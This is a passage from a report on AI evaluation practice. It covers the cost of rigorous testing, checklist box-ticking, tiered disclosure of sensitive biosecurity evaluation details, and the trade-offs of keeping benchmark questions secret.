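Much of this takes little time or money. Researchers can record a version, a date and a prompt in minutes if they do it as they go. Repeated runs, human participants and expert reviews are expensive, and some researchers object that the full set of practices takes too much time and money. The EU code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, which may be more than a small team can spare. The International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest doing the most intensive checks on a small pilot sample that includes difficult cases. Researchers without the resources for such a pilot can still make a smaller claim.

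Box-ticking is a more serious worry. Authors can state on a form that they "considered validity" without showing that they had any evidence of it. Lin similarly complains that reporting checklists standardise what authors disclose but don't settle what evidence a claim needs. Bean and colleagues ask authors to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped, which gives reviewers reasons they can challenge. Chehbouni and colleagues include questions that authors can't answer with a tick, such as whether the concept should be measured at all. Reviewers can also apply a checklist too strictly. Baltes and colleagues tell them to treat a missing version number as a minor correction, and rarely as grounds for rejection.

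Companies have legitimate secrets, and details of some biological tests could help an attacker. These are reasons to limit who sees the details, but not to withhold them from everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would get the main findings, the results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would also get detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats. Specific weaknesses and private datasets would stay private. Similarly, the EU code has companies keep detailed records of their evaluations, which the EU's AI Office can request, and publish a summary from which they may remove sensitive commercial information. These arrangements protect secrets, but the public then has to rely on the regulator to notice a bad test.

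Publishing test items creates a different problem, contamination, so Bean and colleagues recommend holding some back. In August 2026, NIST went further with a programme that tests models on unseen data in a sealed environment, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret also makes faulty ones harder to find. Reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks and their tests, which outsiders can't do with a secret benchmark. Its operator could have independent reviewers inspect the questions in confidence, then publish the share found to be faulty. It could also release old questions once new ones have replaced them.
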